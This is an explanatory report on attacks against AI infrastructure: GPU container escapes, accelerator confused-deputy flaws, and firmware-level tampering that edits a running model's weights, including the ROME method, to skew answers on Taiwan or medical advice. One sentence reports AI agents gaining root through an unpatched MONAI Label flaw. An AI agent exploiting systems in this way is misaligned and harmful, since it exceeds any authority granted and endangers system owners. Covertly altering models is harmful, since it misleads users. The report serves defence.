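Wiz reported the first flaw to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024. It is listed as CVE-2024-0132 in the public register of security flaws. The toolkit looked for certain library files inside the container, checked that their locations were really inside it, and then attached them one after another. The author of the image controlled all the files involved, and could make a location that had passed the check lead somewhere else by the time the toolkit used it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

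The attacker's container could then read every file on the host, including other customers' data and the passwords of the cloud provider's own systems. It could not write to those files, but Wiz showed that it could gain root by sending commands to the host's container software. Wiz found several cloud providers where the attack would work. At some of them, one customer could have taken over an entire cluster of machines shared by many customers.

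Wiz estimated that the flaw affected over 35 percent of cloud environments. SecHub's *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw could allow access to the underlying host* gives 33 percent, from Wiz's data on more than 100,000 public cloud environments. Both figures probably measure how common the vulnerable software was, not how many environments an outsider could have broken into. A company that runs only its own images is in much less danger than a service that accepts images from strangers. But an employee might still download a hostile image, and keeping the server off the internet would not prevent that.

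NVIDIA released a corrected version, 1.16.2, on 26 September. Wiz (2024) reported that Amazon then updated the ready-made systems its customers use to run containers on GPUs. Systems that attached GPUs through a newer method, the Container Device Interface, did not need the fix because they never ran the faulty code.

The patch was incomplete. Wiz credits NVIDIA's security team with noticing this, while Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* reports that Trend Micro researchers found the problem when they reviewed the patch. NVIDIA registered the remaining flaw separately as CVE-2025-23359 and fixed it in version 1.17.4 in February 2025. The Hacker News (2025) lists the severity of the original flaw as 9.0 out of 10 and the second as 8.3. Operators who had updated promptly in September therefore remained exposed to a serious flaw for more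 than four months after they thought they had fixed it. Wiz withheld the technical details during that time.

NVIDIA's second fix changed the toolkit's default behaviour rather than only adding another check. According to the company's explanation in the vulnerability database GCVE, the toolkit no longer attaches the container's compatibility libraries to the usual place. These libraries help programs run with a driver of a different version. An operator can switch the old behaviour back on, but Trend Micro warns that this brings the danger back.

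Some providers use Google's gVisor to isolate containers more strictly. Wiz confirmed that the 2024 flaw could also expose the host's files inside a gVisor container, although the attack's final step, gaining root access, had to be changed on some systems.

### NVIDIAScape

Wiz demonstrated the next escape in May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that awards researchers prizes for breaking into widely used products. The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, was in a hook that handles the same compatibility libraries, but this time the mistake involved settings rather than files.

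An image can contain environment variables, which are named settings that programs read when they start. These are meant for the customer's own program, but the hook, which ran as root on the host, also accepted them. Some settings affect which code a program loads, so a hostile image could make the hook load the attacker's code and run it with full control of the machine. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the attack required no memory corruption and that the file describing the hostile image was only three lines long.

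From there the attacker could copy or change the data and models of every other customer on the machine. NVIDIAScape has a severity score of 9.0, the same as the 2024 flaw. Wiz estimated that it affected 37 percent of cloud environments, with the same reservation as for the earlier estimate. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) notes that an attacker must already be able to run code on the target with low privileges. That requirement would be a real obstacle in most settings, but a GPU cloud sells this ability to any paying customer.

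NVIDIA published its security notice on 15 July 2025, about two months after the contest, and fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8. Operators who could not update immediately could turn off the hook instead.

In July 2026 NVIDIA disclosed another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2026-24260, which could let an attacker run code and gain privileges. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* gives it a severity of 8.5 and rates the attack as complex to carry out. Version 1.19.1 contains the fix.

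Wiz concluded that operators should never rely on containers alone to separate customers, and should add at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. An attacker who escapes from a container would then land in a virtual machine that belongs to the same customer. Virtual machines have flaws too. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes one that let a virtual machine read the host's memory in live systems at Vercel, a web hosting company. Researchers ran code on the host only in laboratory tests. Even so, with both barriers in place, an attacker generally needs to exploit a flaw in each at the same time.

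### Flaws that need no account

An attacker has to get an image onto the server to use the container flaws. Two other NVIDIA programs have had flaws that anyone with network access to them might exploit without logging in.

Triton Inference Server receives questions for AI models and returns the answers. In August 2025, Wiz published a chain of three flaws in it. Part of Triton exchanges data through an area of memory meant only for its own processes, and an error message revealed that area's name. Triton also lets customers name a memory area for their own data, to save time on copying. It did not check that the named area belonged to the customer, so an outsider could use the leaked name to read and change Triton's internal data.

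Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* says a chain of flaws in NVIDIA's Triton could let an attacker take control of the server, then steal models or alter their answers. Wiz described several ways to take control but withheld the details. Wiz's *CVE-2025-23319* rates the main flaw's severity at 8.1. NVIDIA fixed the chain in version 25.07, less than three months after Wiz reported it.

DCGM Exporter is a monitoring tool that publishes the temperature, workload, memory use and errors of a server's GPUs, normally for the operator's own staff. Between March and May 2026, the security company Lava scanned the internet and found about 2,100 servers that exposed this information publicly. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Lava flags NVIDIA DCGM flaw exposing AI GPU servers* that these servers contained more than 12,000 GPUs and belonged to nearly 300 organisations. Cloud providers told Lava that customers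 had set up most of the exposed services themselves.

About a quarter of the servers also offered debugging pages, which a program's developers use to study its performance. Lava first blamed careless operators, but then found the same pages in NVIDIA's official version of the tool. Enough simultaneous requests to these pages could exhaust the tool's memory and crash it, and might slow AI work on the same machine. Lava tested this only on its own systems. NVIDIA rated the flaw, CVE-2026-47483, at 8.2 and fixed it in version 4.8.2.

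Much of the press coverage dates from October 2026, but Markovic (2026), in *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, dates NVIDIA's own notice to 28 July. The scans that found 2,100 exposed servers took place before that notice, so the figure doesn't show how many remain exposed. Only about 500 of those servers offered the debugging pages an attacker would need to crash the tool. The flaw threatens availability much more than it threatens the models themselves. AMD had a similar problem and confirmed that its own GPU monitoring tool accepted connections from outsiders by default.

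### What attackers have used

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds a flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws only when it has evidence of real attacks (Lee, 2026, *Weekly Security Brief*). In late November 2026, 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker*, which copies the catalogue, did not list NVIDIA among the vendors.

CISA also assesses many new flaws individually. It recorded no exploitation of NVIDIAScape (MITRE, *CVE-2025-23266*), the main Triton flaw (GCVE, 2025) or the DCGM Exporter flaw (OpenCVE, *CVE-2026-47483*, 2026). These assessments carry less weight than the catalogue because CISA made each of them within about two days of the flaw's publication. As of 13 November, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) still reported no evidence of attacks using the toolkit flaw of July 2026, though it adds that this does not prove safety. Red Hat warns that changes an attacker makes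 through such a flaw may not appear in the system's logs, so these attacks can be hard to notice.

Attackers have also broken into GPUStack, an open-source program that manages AI models across several GPU machines. GPUStack treated any request that seemed to come from its own machine as the administrator's. Many operators place a web server in front of GPUStack on the same machine, which made every visitor's request look local. Suriq's *GPUStack CVE-2026-102895* (2026) reports that attackers used the flaw on a working installation to run their own commands. Cornelißen (2026), in *GPUStack-Lücke macht Angreifer zum Admin*, adds that they could read passwords for cloud services and create access keys that would keep working. The flaw has a severity of 9.8. CISA added it to the catalogue on 9 November 2026, 101 days after GPUStack's developers announced a fix.

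In an attack the same month, AI agents gained root through an unpatched flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026).

### The objection that software is the easier route

A common objection to research on hardware attacks is that attackers don't need them while ordinary software flaws remain, and Wiz's work supports this. Its researchers first looked at whether a shared GPU could leak one customer's data to another, but Wiz says they set this aside when they saw how many openings the toolkit might offer. With NVIDIAScape, they then needed only a three-line file to get root on any server with the vulnerable toolkit. GPUThor, by contrast, took days to get past error correction. In the known break-ins at GPUStack installations, the attackers needed neither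 a container escape nor any knowledge of GPUs.

The objection is right for most attackers, but it is weaker for a patient attacker who wants a particular company's model. Careful operators can install the toolkit's updates, close the monitoring tool to outsiders and give each customer a virtual machine, but no update can strengthen the memory cells of a card they already own. Tampering with a server's firmware, unlike a container escape, can also survive a reinstall of the operating system.

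Attackers can also combine software flaws with hardware attacks, as GPUBreach did with errors in NVIDIA's driver. A flaw like GPUStack's would let Rowhammer attackers run code on a GPU without renting it. The exposed monitoring data would also help them choose a target, because it includes each GPU's exact model. Fixing software flaws therefore makes some hardware attacks harder.

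## AI chips in phones and devices that bypass the operating system

Like shared GPU servers, phones run programs from many strangers, and some of those programs can use the phone's AI accelerator. The accelerator usually shares memory with the rest of the phone. If nothing checks the memory addresses the accelerator receives, an app may be able to use it to read or change data that the operating system keeps from the app. In *Speed Kills*, Danduri and Machiry (2026) found such attacks feasible on six of the seven accelerators they examined. That is a laboratory result, but attackers have used related flaws in phone GPU and signal-processor drivers against real people.

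### Why devices have their own AI chips

Phones use AI to recognise faces, improve photos and transcribe speech. Doing this on the phone keeps private data off the internet, works without a connection and avoids the wait for a distant server. Security cameras use AI to pick out people. Cars use it to detect pedestrians and other vehicles, and they run it on board because a lost connection could cause a crash. A CPU could do the same calculations, but it would take longer and use more power than an AI chip.

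The accelerator may be an NPU, a GPU or a digital signal processor (DSP), a type originally designed for sound and images. It often shares a chip (a "system on a chip") and memory with the CPU. Someone with physical access to the device may also be able to use its power use and radio emissions to learn about the AI model it runs, but the attacks described here need only software.

In a talk also called *Speed Kills*, Danduri explained how an app uses an NPU, with software from the Dutch chipmaker NXP as the example. The driver first sets aside memory that the app, the kernel and the NPU can use. It also adds the app's input and output to the NPU's page table so the NPU can find them. A software library inside the app then writes a list of commands into the shared memory. In simplified form, these might tell the NPU to read a photo at one address, apply the model's weights from another and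 write the answer to a third. The app then submits the commands through the driver. Vendors let apps write directly into shared memory because every call to the kernel takes time.

Qualcomm, whose chips are in many Android phones, gives apps less freedom on its DSPs. According to Check Point Research, the driver puts an app's request in a queue, and software on the DSP then runs a function that Qualcomm or the phone's maker supplied. The driver still manages the memory that the app and the DSP share, and mistakes in managing it have led to serious flaws.

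### How an accelerator becomes a confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program or device that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The term comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. In an account by the software company TinyFish, a user around 1977 told a compiler, a program that translates code, to write its debugging output to a file that held the billing records. The compiler overwrote the records because it had permission to write there and did not check whether the user did. Norm Hardy named the problem when he published the story in 1988.

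A malicious app can use an AI accelerator to read memory that the operating system blocks it from reading directly. The CPU's page tables stop other apps from reading a banking app's memory, but the accelerator does not use those tables. Suppose a malicious app asks the accelerator to process a photo but gives the address of the banking app's memory as the photo's location. If neither the driver nor the hardware checks the address, the accelerator reads the banking data, processes it like a photo and puts the result where the malicious app can read it.

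An app can write to memory it doesn't own in much the same way. It gives the accelerator an address in that memory as the place to store the output, and the accelerator overwrites whatever is there. If the memory belongs to the kernel, the app may be able to take over the device.

The accelerator often lacks the information needed to block unauthorized memory access. In the design that Danduri described, all apps share one set of NPU page tables. The NPU keeps no record of which app sent a command or which memory that app may use. Keeping the kernel's memory out of the tables would therefore protect the kernel but not other apps.

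Danduri's demonstration required only the ability to corrupt four bytes of a program's stack, the area where the program keeps temporary data. A small flaw in a legitimate app could give an attacker that ability, so the attacker does not necessarily need to install a malicious app.

### What the Speed Kills study found

Danduri and Machiry describe their work as the first in-depth study of confused deputy attacks through AI accelerators, in which a malicious app gets the accelerator to perform operations that the app itself has no right to perform. Much of the software that prepares commands for these chips is closed, so the researchers built a tool called DeputyHunt to work out the relevant parts of each design. It combines a large language model with static analysis, which examines code without running it, and dynamic analysis, which observes code as it runs. The researchers used the results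 to judge whether each accelerator was vulnerable.

The seven accelerators came from Google, NVIDIA, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, Rockchip and Amazon Web Services. The six vulnerable designs affect more than 128 systems on a chip and more than 100 million devices. The vendors acknowledged the findings, which are now registered as CVE-2025-66425.

The figure of 100 million, like Wiz's estimates for the container flaws, measures only how common the affected products are. An attacker must first run code on the device. This is fairly easy on a phone, because owners often install apps, but a camera or car may run only its manufacturer's software, and the attacker would then need another flaw to get in. The study's seven vendors do not include Qualcomm, MediaTek, Apple or Samsung, which supply the chips in most phones.

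Other research shows similar problems in phone accelerators. In January 2026, Imagination Technologies, which designs GPUs for other companies' chips, disclosed a flaw that let an unprivileged program make the GPU write to any page of physical memory, including memory the kernel was using. The flaw amounts to a confused deputy, in which a program gets a more privileged component to misuse its access.

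Google's June 2026 security bulletin included two flaws in its EdgeTPU accelerator, one rated high severity and the other critical. CertiK's *AI Security Must Go Beyond the Model* explains that an attacker might use the connection between Android and the EdgeTPU to run unauthorised operations on the accelerator or read data stored there. CertiK sells security services and found the flaws itself, so it has a reason to stress the flaws' importance, but it says they do not put every AI device at risk.

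### Flaws that attackers have used on phones

Unlike the NVIDIA container flaws, flaws in phone accelerator drivers are known to have been used in real attacks. In 2024 the human rights organisation Amnesty International sent crash logs that an attack had left on phones to Google's Threat Analysis Group, which tracks government-backed hackers. Jenkins (2024), of Google's Project Zero, which looks for unknown flaws, describes how the logs led to the discovery of six flaws in one Qualcomm DSP driver within two and a half months. Attackers had already used at least one of the six.

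The best-known of these, CVE-2024-43047, is a use-after-free flaw, in which the driver kept using memory after releasing it. An attacker can sometimes put other data there in the meantime and so control what the driver does next. TechTarget's *High severity Qualcomm zero day vulnerability under attack* gives its severity as 7.8 out of 10. GCVE (2024) links the flaw to Amnesty's report on the surveillance of activists and other members of civil society in Serbia.

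In June 2025 Qualcomm (2025) listed three flaws in its Adreno GPUs that, according to Google's findings, "may be under limited, targeted exploitation". *From graphics driver to root shell* (Pazukhin, 2026) analyses one of them on Samsung phones. The flaw let an app make the GPU use page tables that the app had written, so the GPU could read or write any physical address.

Samsung's phones have several extra defences for this kind of situation. In one of them, a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the kernel, stops even a compromised kernel from changing certain important data. But the hypervisor checks only what the CPU does, and the GPU writes directly to memory. The GPU has its own IOMMU, but on these phones its settings allowed the GPU to reach the kernel's memory. Pazukhin concludes that attackers who exploit a Qualcomm GPU can get past all four Samsung defences in the analysis. Pazukhin's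 employer, Jamf, sells phone security software and recommends additional protection, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but a defence that monitors only the CPU clearly cannot stop a device that bypasses the CPU.

Attackers can also reach a GPU driver through a web page. *Hackers used Chrome and Snapdragon GPU flaws to hack Android phones* (Sharma, 2026) describes a campaign, uncovered by the security firm Sekoia, that combined a flaw in the Chrome browser with one in the Adreno driver. Both flaws already had patches. Victims only had to open an infected page in an outdated version of Chrome, and the attackers could then steal saved logins, browsing history and Wi-Fi passwords.

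The DSP flaw of 2024 was a programming mistake in a driver, which runs on the CPU, and the attack corrupted the kernel's memory without the DSP accessing anything forbidden. In the confused deputy attacks described in *Speed Kills*, the accelerator itself does the forbidden reading or writing, and the driver may be working exactly as designed. The Adreno flaw that Pazukhin studied shares features of both, since a missing check on one command let the GPU act as a confused deputy. The victim may notice no difference, but a programmer can correct a single mistake or add a missing check much more easily than a vendor can redesign how an accelerator uses memory.

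### Remedies and what they cost

An IOMMU can limit the accelerator to the memory it needs. To protect the kernel and also protect apps from one another, the driver has to give each app's jobs their own set of permitted addresses and switch sets when the accelerator moves to another app. The switching and the address lookups take time. Some vendors instead make large regions of memory permanently available to the accelerator, which is faster but exposes more data.

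The IOMMU also depends on the driver that controls it. Black Hat's *The Way to Android Root* (2024) lists two use-after-free flaws in Qualcomm code that manages the GPU's IOMMU, and rates one as easy to exploit reliably. Researchers reported both in December 2023, and Qualcomm included them in its July 2024 bulletin.

Danduri proposed that the driver check every command before the accelerator receives it. This requires no new hardware, but the driver has to know where each type of command stores its addresses, and vendors might have to publish software they now keep closed. The driver would also need to stop the app from changing commands after the check. Otherwise, it would have the same kind of time-of-check to time-of-use flaw as NVIDIA's Container Toolkit. Checking commands would also remove some of the speed that vendors gained by avoiding the kernel.

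In another of Danduri's proposals, the accelerator must check with the CPU before it reads or writes memory to confirm that the current job may use that address. Danduri and Machiry tested a defence of this kind, which they call on-demand validation, in a simulator and found that it made programs take about 15 percent longer. They call this slowdown minimal, but it was 0.56 percent for a matrix multiplication test and 47 percent for MobileNetV2, an image-recognition network designed for phones. A 47 percent slowdown would mean a camera running MobileNetV2 processed about a third fewer images per second. The hardware was simulated, so the slowdown on a real chip could be larger or smaller.

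A phone's maker can also restrict which apps can reach the driver. In a survey of three Android phones published in June 2024, Jenkins found that ordinary apps could use the GPU driver more consistently than any other driver. On Google's Pixel 7, an app seemed to need the help of a more privileged program to use the EdgeTPU, and that program helped only apps on an approved list. This restriction does not slow the calculations, but it keeps other developers from using the chip directly. It protects the phone only as long as the approved apps are trustworthy, and Jenkins still found a significant flaw in the EdgeTPU driver.

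Some of this exposure may bring the owner no benefit. GitHub's *Fall of the machines* describes a study of the Qualcomm NPU driver on a Samsung Galaxy A71, in which the researcher could not tell whether any app used the NPU. Even Qualcomm's software for running neural networks on Android did not seem to use it. Owners would lose very little if a driver like this were removed or blocked. NCC Group (2024), a security consultancy, recommends that developers of AI devices examine the accelerators, their drivers and their programming interfaces for possible attacks.

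### Why old devices stay vulnerable

A fix for a phone accelerator usually has to pass from the chipmaker to the phone's maker and then to the owner. Researchers reported the flaw CVE-2024-43047 to Qualcomm on 29 July 2024, and Qualcomm began notifying its customers on 2 September. The flaw became public on 7 October. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2024-43047*, CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited flaws the next day and set a deadline of 29 October to install the fix or stop using the product. Phone makers still had to prepare their own updates. The flaw also affected products other than phones, including Qualcomm's video-conferencing systems, according to GCVE's list.

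Qualcomm was slower to fix some of the other flaws in the same driver. Two of the six remained unfixed after 90 days, the industry's usual deadline, and one of these still had no fix 145 days after Google reported it. Qualcomm introduced a new generation of the driver in May 2025. In a 2026 conference talk, Gong described seven flaws in the old generation and four in the new one, and showed that an app with no permissions could reach the driver.

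Even a phone with every available update may lack a fix. Jenkins found a flaw in MediaTek's driver for a chip that decodes images. An automated tool had already found the error, and in July 2021 MediaTek fixed it in some versions of the driver but not others, apparently without realising that it was a security problem. An Asus phone in the survey had the fix, but a fully updated Xiaomi phone that still received security updates did not.

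Phones eventually stop receiving updates. Azad (2020) used a flaw in Samsung's NPU driver to take control of the kernel on a Galaxy S10. Samsung released a patch in November 2020, about three months after a colleague of Azad's reported problems in the driver, but only for devices that still qualified for security updates.

Cars and security cameras often stay in use much longer than phones, and their owners may never install an update. If the maker left the accelerator's IOMMU too permissive, a software update can tighten the settings. An update cannot add an IOMMU to an accelerator built without one, but the maker can add checks to the driver at some loss of speed.

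## Changing a model through the server's firmware

AI servers contain small processors that the operating system does not control, such as the baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets administrators manage a server remotely. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium, working with NVIDIA, showed that an attacker who controls such a processor could change a running model's answers on chosen subjects. This was a laboratory demonstration with important protections switched off. But attackers have broken into the BMCs of real servers, and in 2025 CISA listed a flaw in widely used BMC software as exploited.

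### What a server's firmware can reach

A BMC has its own processor, memory and storage chip, and usually its own network port. Administrators can use it to restart the server, see the server's screen, change its startup settings, install an operating system remotely or replace the firmware that starts the CPU. An attacker who takes over the BMC can do all of this.

Some BMCs can also reach the host's memory directly. In 2018 the researchers Périgaud, Gazet and Czarny used the BMC in a common generation of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) servers to take control of the running operating system by changing its memory.

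Many AI servers have another independent computer, the data processing unit (DPU), which is a network card with its own processor and operating system. Cloud companies use it to handle network traffic and storage and to isolate customers from each other, so that even a customer with root access to the server cannot interfere with these functions. The DPU can reach the host's memory through direct memory access, within any limits the IOMMU sets.

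Network cards, drives and GPUs also run firmware. Eclypsium estimates that one AI server contains dozens of components and thousands of compiled programs. Few operators could examine all of these themselves, and much of the code is closed source.

### Why reinstalling the operating system does not help

Reinstalling an operating system replaces what is on the server's drives. The BMC's firmware and the firmware that starts the CPU are each stored in their own chip on the main board. A normal installation writes to neither chip, so a malicious change to either one survives even if the operator replaces every drive.

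A change to a model's weights in memory disappears when the operator reloads the model from a clean file, but malicious firmware could make the same change again after the reload.

Security software on the host is unlikely to detect such tampering. It runs on the main CPU and gets its information about files, programs and network connections from the operating system. The BMC's programs run on a separate processor, and their traffic can leave through a separate network port. When a DPU writes to the host's memory, the CPU executes no instruction that the operating system could record.

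When the host queries the BMC for its firmware version, the firmware itself supplies the answer, so compromised firmware can report a false version. In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, malicious BMC firmware that attackers had used to wipe disks on HPE servers. When an administrator tried to install a clean version, iLOBleed blocked the update but reported that it had succeeded.

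### The Eclypsium demonstration

Eclypsium published its findings on 29 October 2026, after sharing them with CNN. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes NVIDIA as a partner in the demonstration.

The attack relies on the time between checking a model and using it. A careful operator verifies the model's files before loading them, but the serving program then copies the weights into memory, where a sufficiently privileged component can change them. International Business Times' *AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds* (2026) quotes Eclypsium's term for this, an "integrity gap" between the model that the operator verified and the one producing answers. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit had the same kind of weakness because it checked a file's location and used it a moment later. The gap is much longer for a model, which may stay in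 memory for weeks.

Eclypsium assumed that the attacker already had some access. *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish account of CNN's report, reports that the attacker needs access to the DPU or the BMC and that the relevant protections must be off. From the DPU, the attacker can read and change code and data in the machine's memory. The attacker can therefore reach the weights, because they usually pass through host memory on their way to the GPU. The attacker could later alter the host software that controls the GPU.

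The researchers reported remotely changing a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. They also reported that an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking medical care at once. According to the Taiwanese report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), the attack took less than a minute and gave users no sign that anything had changed. That time probably covers only changing the model, not breaking into the DPU or BMC.

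These two news accounts omit many details needed to judge the results. They describe the machine only as an NVIDIA platform and do not name the AI model. Kalaycı writes that the Taiwan forecast rose significantly but gives no figures. Chatbots sometimes give bad medical advice without any tampering, but neither account reports how many times the researchers asked about chest pain or compares the answers with those of the unaltered model. It is also unclear how well the altered models performed on other questions, which affects how soon an operator would notice the tampering.

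A state might use such an attack against a particular group of users, and Kalaycı names China, Russia and the United States as countries that could. Programmers may be a more useful target than people who ask about Taiwan. Geller quotes a passage in which Eclypsium suggests, but does not demonstrate, that an altered model could write code with weaker security checks or choose an unsafe software component. The flaw would remain in the customer's product even after the operator repaired the model.

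### How an edit can change one answer and spare the rest

GPUHammer's bit flips damage a model so badly that its operator would soon notice. Steering a model towards a chosen answer requires a calculated change to many weights. The accounts of Eclypsium's work do not identify its method, but academic researchers have published several ways to do this. One of the best known is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), from 2022, which can change a language model so that its answers put the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

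A layer of the model multiplies its input, a list of numbers x, by a table of weights W. ROME adds a correction to the table that it builds from two lists of numbers, u and v:

W′ = W + uvᵀ, so that W′x = Wx + u(v · x).

Here v · x is a single number, found by multiplying each number in v by the matching number in x and adding the results. It measures how strongly the input x resembles the pattern v. If v matches the pattern the model uses for the Eiffel Tower, a question about the tower makes v · x large, and the layer adds a large multiple of u to its output. The editor chooses u so that this addition leads the model to answer "Rome".

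Suppose v is (1, 0) and u is (0, 3). An input of (1, 0) gives v · x = 1, so the layer's output changes by (0, 3). An input of (0, 1) gives v · x = 0, so the output stays the same. In a real model, related subjects have similar patterns, so an edit about the Eiffel Tower may also affect some answers about Paris. Still, a general test of the model's accuracy could easily miss the change.

A model's forecast about Taiwan is harder to change than a single fact, because users can ask about it in many ways and the model may reason at length before it answers. The missing figures would be useful for this reason too.

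ROME also works on a model that is already running. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (*Hands Off*, 2026) used it in a laboratory attack in which a malicious software module rewrote a model's weights in GPU memory. The attack ran from ordinary software on the host and needed no firmware access. Geller also describes the host, with its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target. An attacker who wants to alter a model once therefore has little reason to attack the BMC. Firmware is more useful to an attacker who wants to stay hidden and keep access after the operator has cleaned the machine.

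### NVIDIA's reply

An NVIDIA spokesperson reportedly said that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them. Eclypsium argues that security controls work only as well as operators configure and use them. The two companies seem to agree about what is technically possible, since the attack required the protections to be off, but they differ over how reassuring that is.

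NVIDIA is right that an IOMMU with strict settings should stop a DPU from writing to arbitrary memory addresses. But operators do not always enable it, because it is off by default in the BIOS and can slow traffic between devices. The IOMMU is also a weaker defence against an attacker in the BMC, who on many servers can disable it by changing the startup settings and restarting the machine. The restart would interrupt the AI service, so an attentive operator might ask why it happened.

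NVIDIA also pointed to its new Open Agent Safety Platform. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents*, describes it as a combination of hardware and software that can quarantine an AI agent within milliseconds. The platform should help when an agent does something forbidden, but it is less clear that it would catch a chatbot that breaks no rule and gives a worse answer about chest pain.

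Two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings at CNN's request and considered them credible and worth taking seriously. Neither Kalaycı nor 何 reports that the experts repeated the attack. Eclypsium also briefed CISA and the US National Security Agency (NSA).

Eclypsium sells the kind of protection that its findings encourage customers to buy. In June 2025 the company released a version of its security platform for AI and GPU infrastructure, and it counts leading AI cloud providers among its customers. NVIDIA's involvement makes the demonstration more believable, because a chipmaker gains little from showing that someone can tamper with models on its own platform. But NVIDIA also sells security products, so neither company is a neutral judge of how common the danger is.

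### Flaws and break-ins outside the laboratory

The demonstration assumed access to a DPU or BMC, and a flaw in MegaRAC shows one way to get it. MegaRAC is BMC software from the American company AMI, and many server makers build their own BMC firmware on it. In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, which let an attacker skip the login and act as an administrator. The flaw has a severity score of 10 out of 10. Eclypsium confirmed it on machines including HPE's Cray XD670, an AI server with eight NVIDIA GPUs.

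AMI released a fix the same month, but operators could not install it directly. Each server maker first had to add it to its own firmware, much as phone makers have to adapt Qualcomm's fixes. Operators then had to update the BMCs, which usually requires server downtime.

CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 25 June 2025, the first time it had listed one in a BMC. It did not name the attackers or the victims, and there is no public evidence that anyone used the flaw to alter an AI model. The listing shows that criminals or spies consider BMCs worth attacking, though they may only want lasting access to a server, whatever it runs.

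Cloudborne is a weakness that could let code planted in a rented server's BMC pass to the next customer. In its 2019 study, Eclypsium rented a whole server from IBM's cloud service SoftLayer, made a harmless one-bit change to the BMC's firmware and created an extra BMC user account. It then returned the server and rented it again. IBM had deleted the account, but the altered firmware was still there.

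IBM rated the problem as low severity, while Eclypsium calculated a severity score of 9.3. IBM still began reinstalling the factory firmware on every BMC between customers, even when the version already looked current. That was the right remedy for the problem Eclypsium had found, but it would not necessarily remove malware like iLOBleed, which falsely reported that updates had been installed, unless the provider wrote to the chip without going through the BMC.

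The study involved one provider, and it is several years old. But renting whole servers has become more common with AI, because customers who train large models often want to avoid the overhead of virtual machines. A customer with root on such a server has much more direct access to its firmware than one inside a container. Eclypsium's *Technical Blueprint Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* warns that some machines move between classified and unclassified work.

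### Signed firmware, secure boot and the root of trust

Most server makers now sign their firmware. The maker calculates a fingerprint of the file, a short number that changes if the file is altered, and signs it with a secret key. The BMC checks the signature with the matching public key before it installs an update. An attacker without the secret key should not be able to make a file that passes this check.

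The signature check can itself be faulty. In September 2025 the security company Binarly described two flaws in Supermicro's BMCs that let altered firmware pass as genuine. The BMC read the list of parts to check from the file it was checking, so an attacker could change the list to point the check at clean data. One of the flaws bypassed Supermicro's fix for an earlier flaw that NVIDIA's researchers had reported. Old firmware with known flaws still carries a valid signature, so the BMC also has to refuse versions older than a set limit.

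Checking updates doesn't stop an attacker who can write to the storage chip in some other way, so secure boot repeats the check every time the device starts. Each program verifies the next before running it, until the operating system is running. The main CPU and the BMC each need their own chain of checks.

No earlier program can check the first one in the chain, so the maker puts it where software cannot change it, usually in permanent memory inside a chip. The maker also fixes the public key, or a fingerprint of it, in the hardware. Together they form a hardware root of trust. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA have backed Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that chipmakers can build into their processors. One of the two flaws Binarly found bypassed Supermicro's root of trust for the BMC, so a root of trust does not guarantee that every later check is sound.

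A related method, measured boot, keeps a record of what started but does not block anything. A security chip holds a value R, which it updates before each new program runs:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(program)).

The function H calculates a fingerprint, and ‖ joins two values end to end. Each result depends on all the earlier ones, so changing a program or the order in which programs start changes the final value. Malicious firmware that starts later cannot set R back to the expected value, because the chip only allows updates of this form. The chip can sign R and send it to another computer, which compares it with the value for a clean machine.

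These measures mainly protect startup. An attacker using the MegaRAC flaw could log in to genuine, correctly signed firmware and use its normal functions, and the record would show nothing wrong. Intel acknowledges that attestation concentrates on measurements from boot or launch and leaves a gap while programs are running. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes a framework from the American non-profit MITRE that tries to close this gap. It checks the hardware, then the software the operator meant to load, and then keeps checking whether the running system still matches.

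An easier precaution is to restrict network access to the BMC. In 2023 the NSA and CISA advised operators to put BMCs on an isolated network, replace default passwords and install updates. Isolation prevents an attacker on the internet from reaching the login page, even if the page has flaws. It does not help against someone already on the server, who could exploit the MegaRAC flaw through an internal connection between the host and the BMC. A provider that rents out whole servers therefore needs to block that route as well.

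### Checking the weights in memory

Operators can also check whether the weights in the GPU's memory have changed. They calculate a fingerprint of the weights on a machine they trust, then regularly compare it with a fingerprint of the weights in memory. Changing even one bit changes the fingerprint, so the method would detect both a ROME edit and a Rowhammer flip. A signature on the model's files covers only what the operator loads, so it cannot detect later changes in memory.

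The check should not take much computing time. A group of 32 TPUs can read a model with 200 billion weights in about 10 milliseconds, so reading it once a minute would use about one six-thousandth of their time. Calculating a secure fingerprint takes longer than reading, but the operator could check a small part of the model at a time.

A serving program may also split, compress or rearrange the weights as it loads them, so the operator needs a fingerprint of the weights as loaded as well as one of the original file. If a model keeps learning while in use, the operator would need a new fingerprint after each authorised update.

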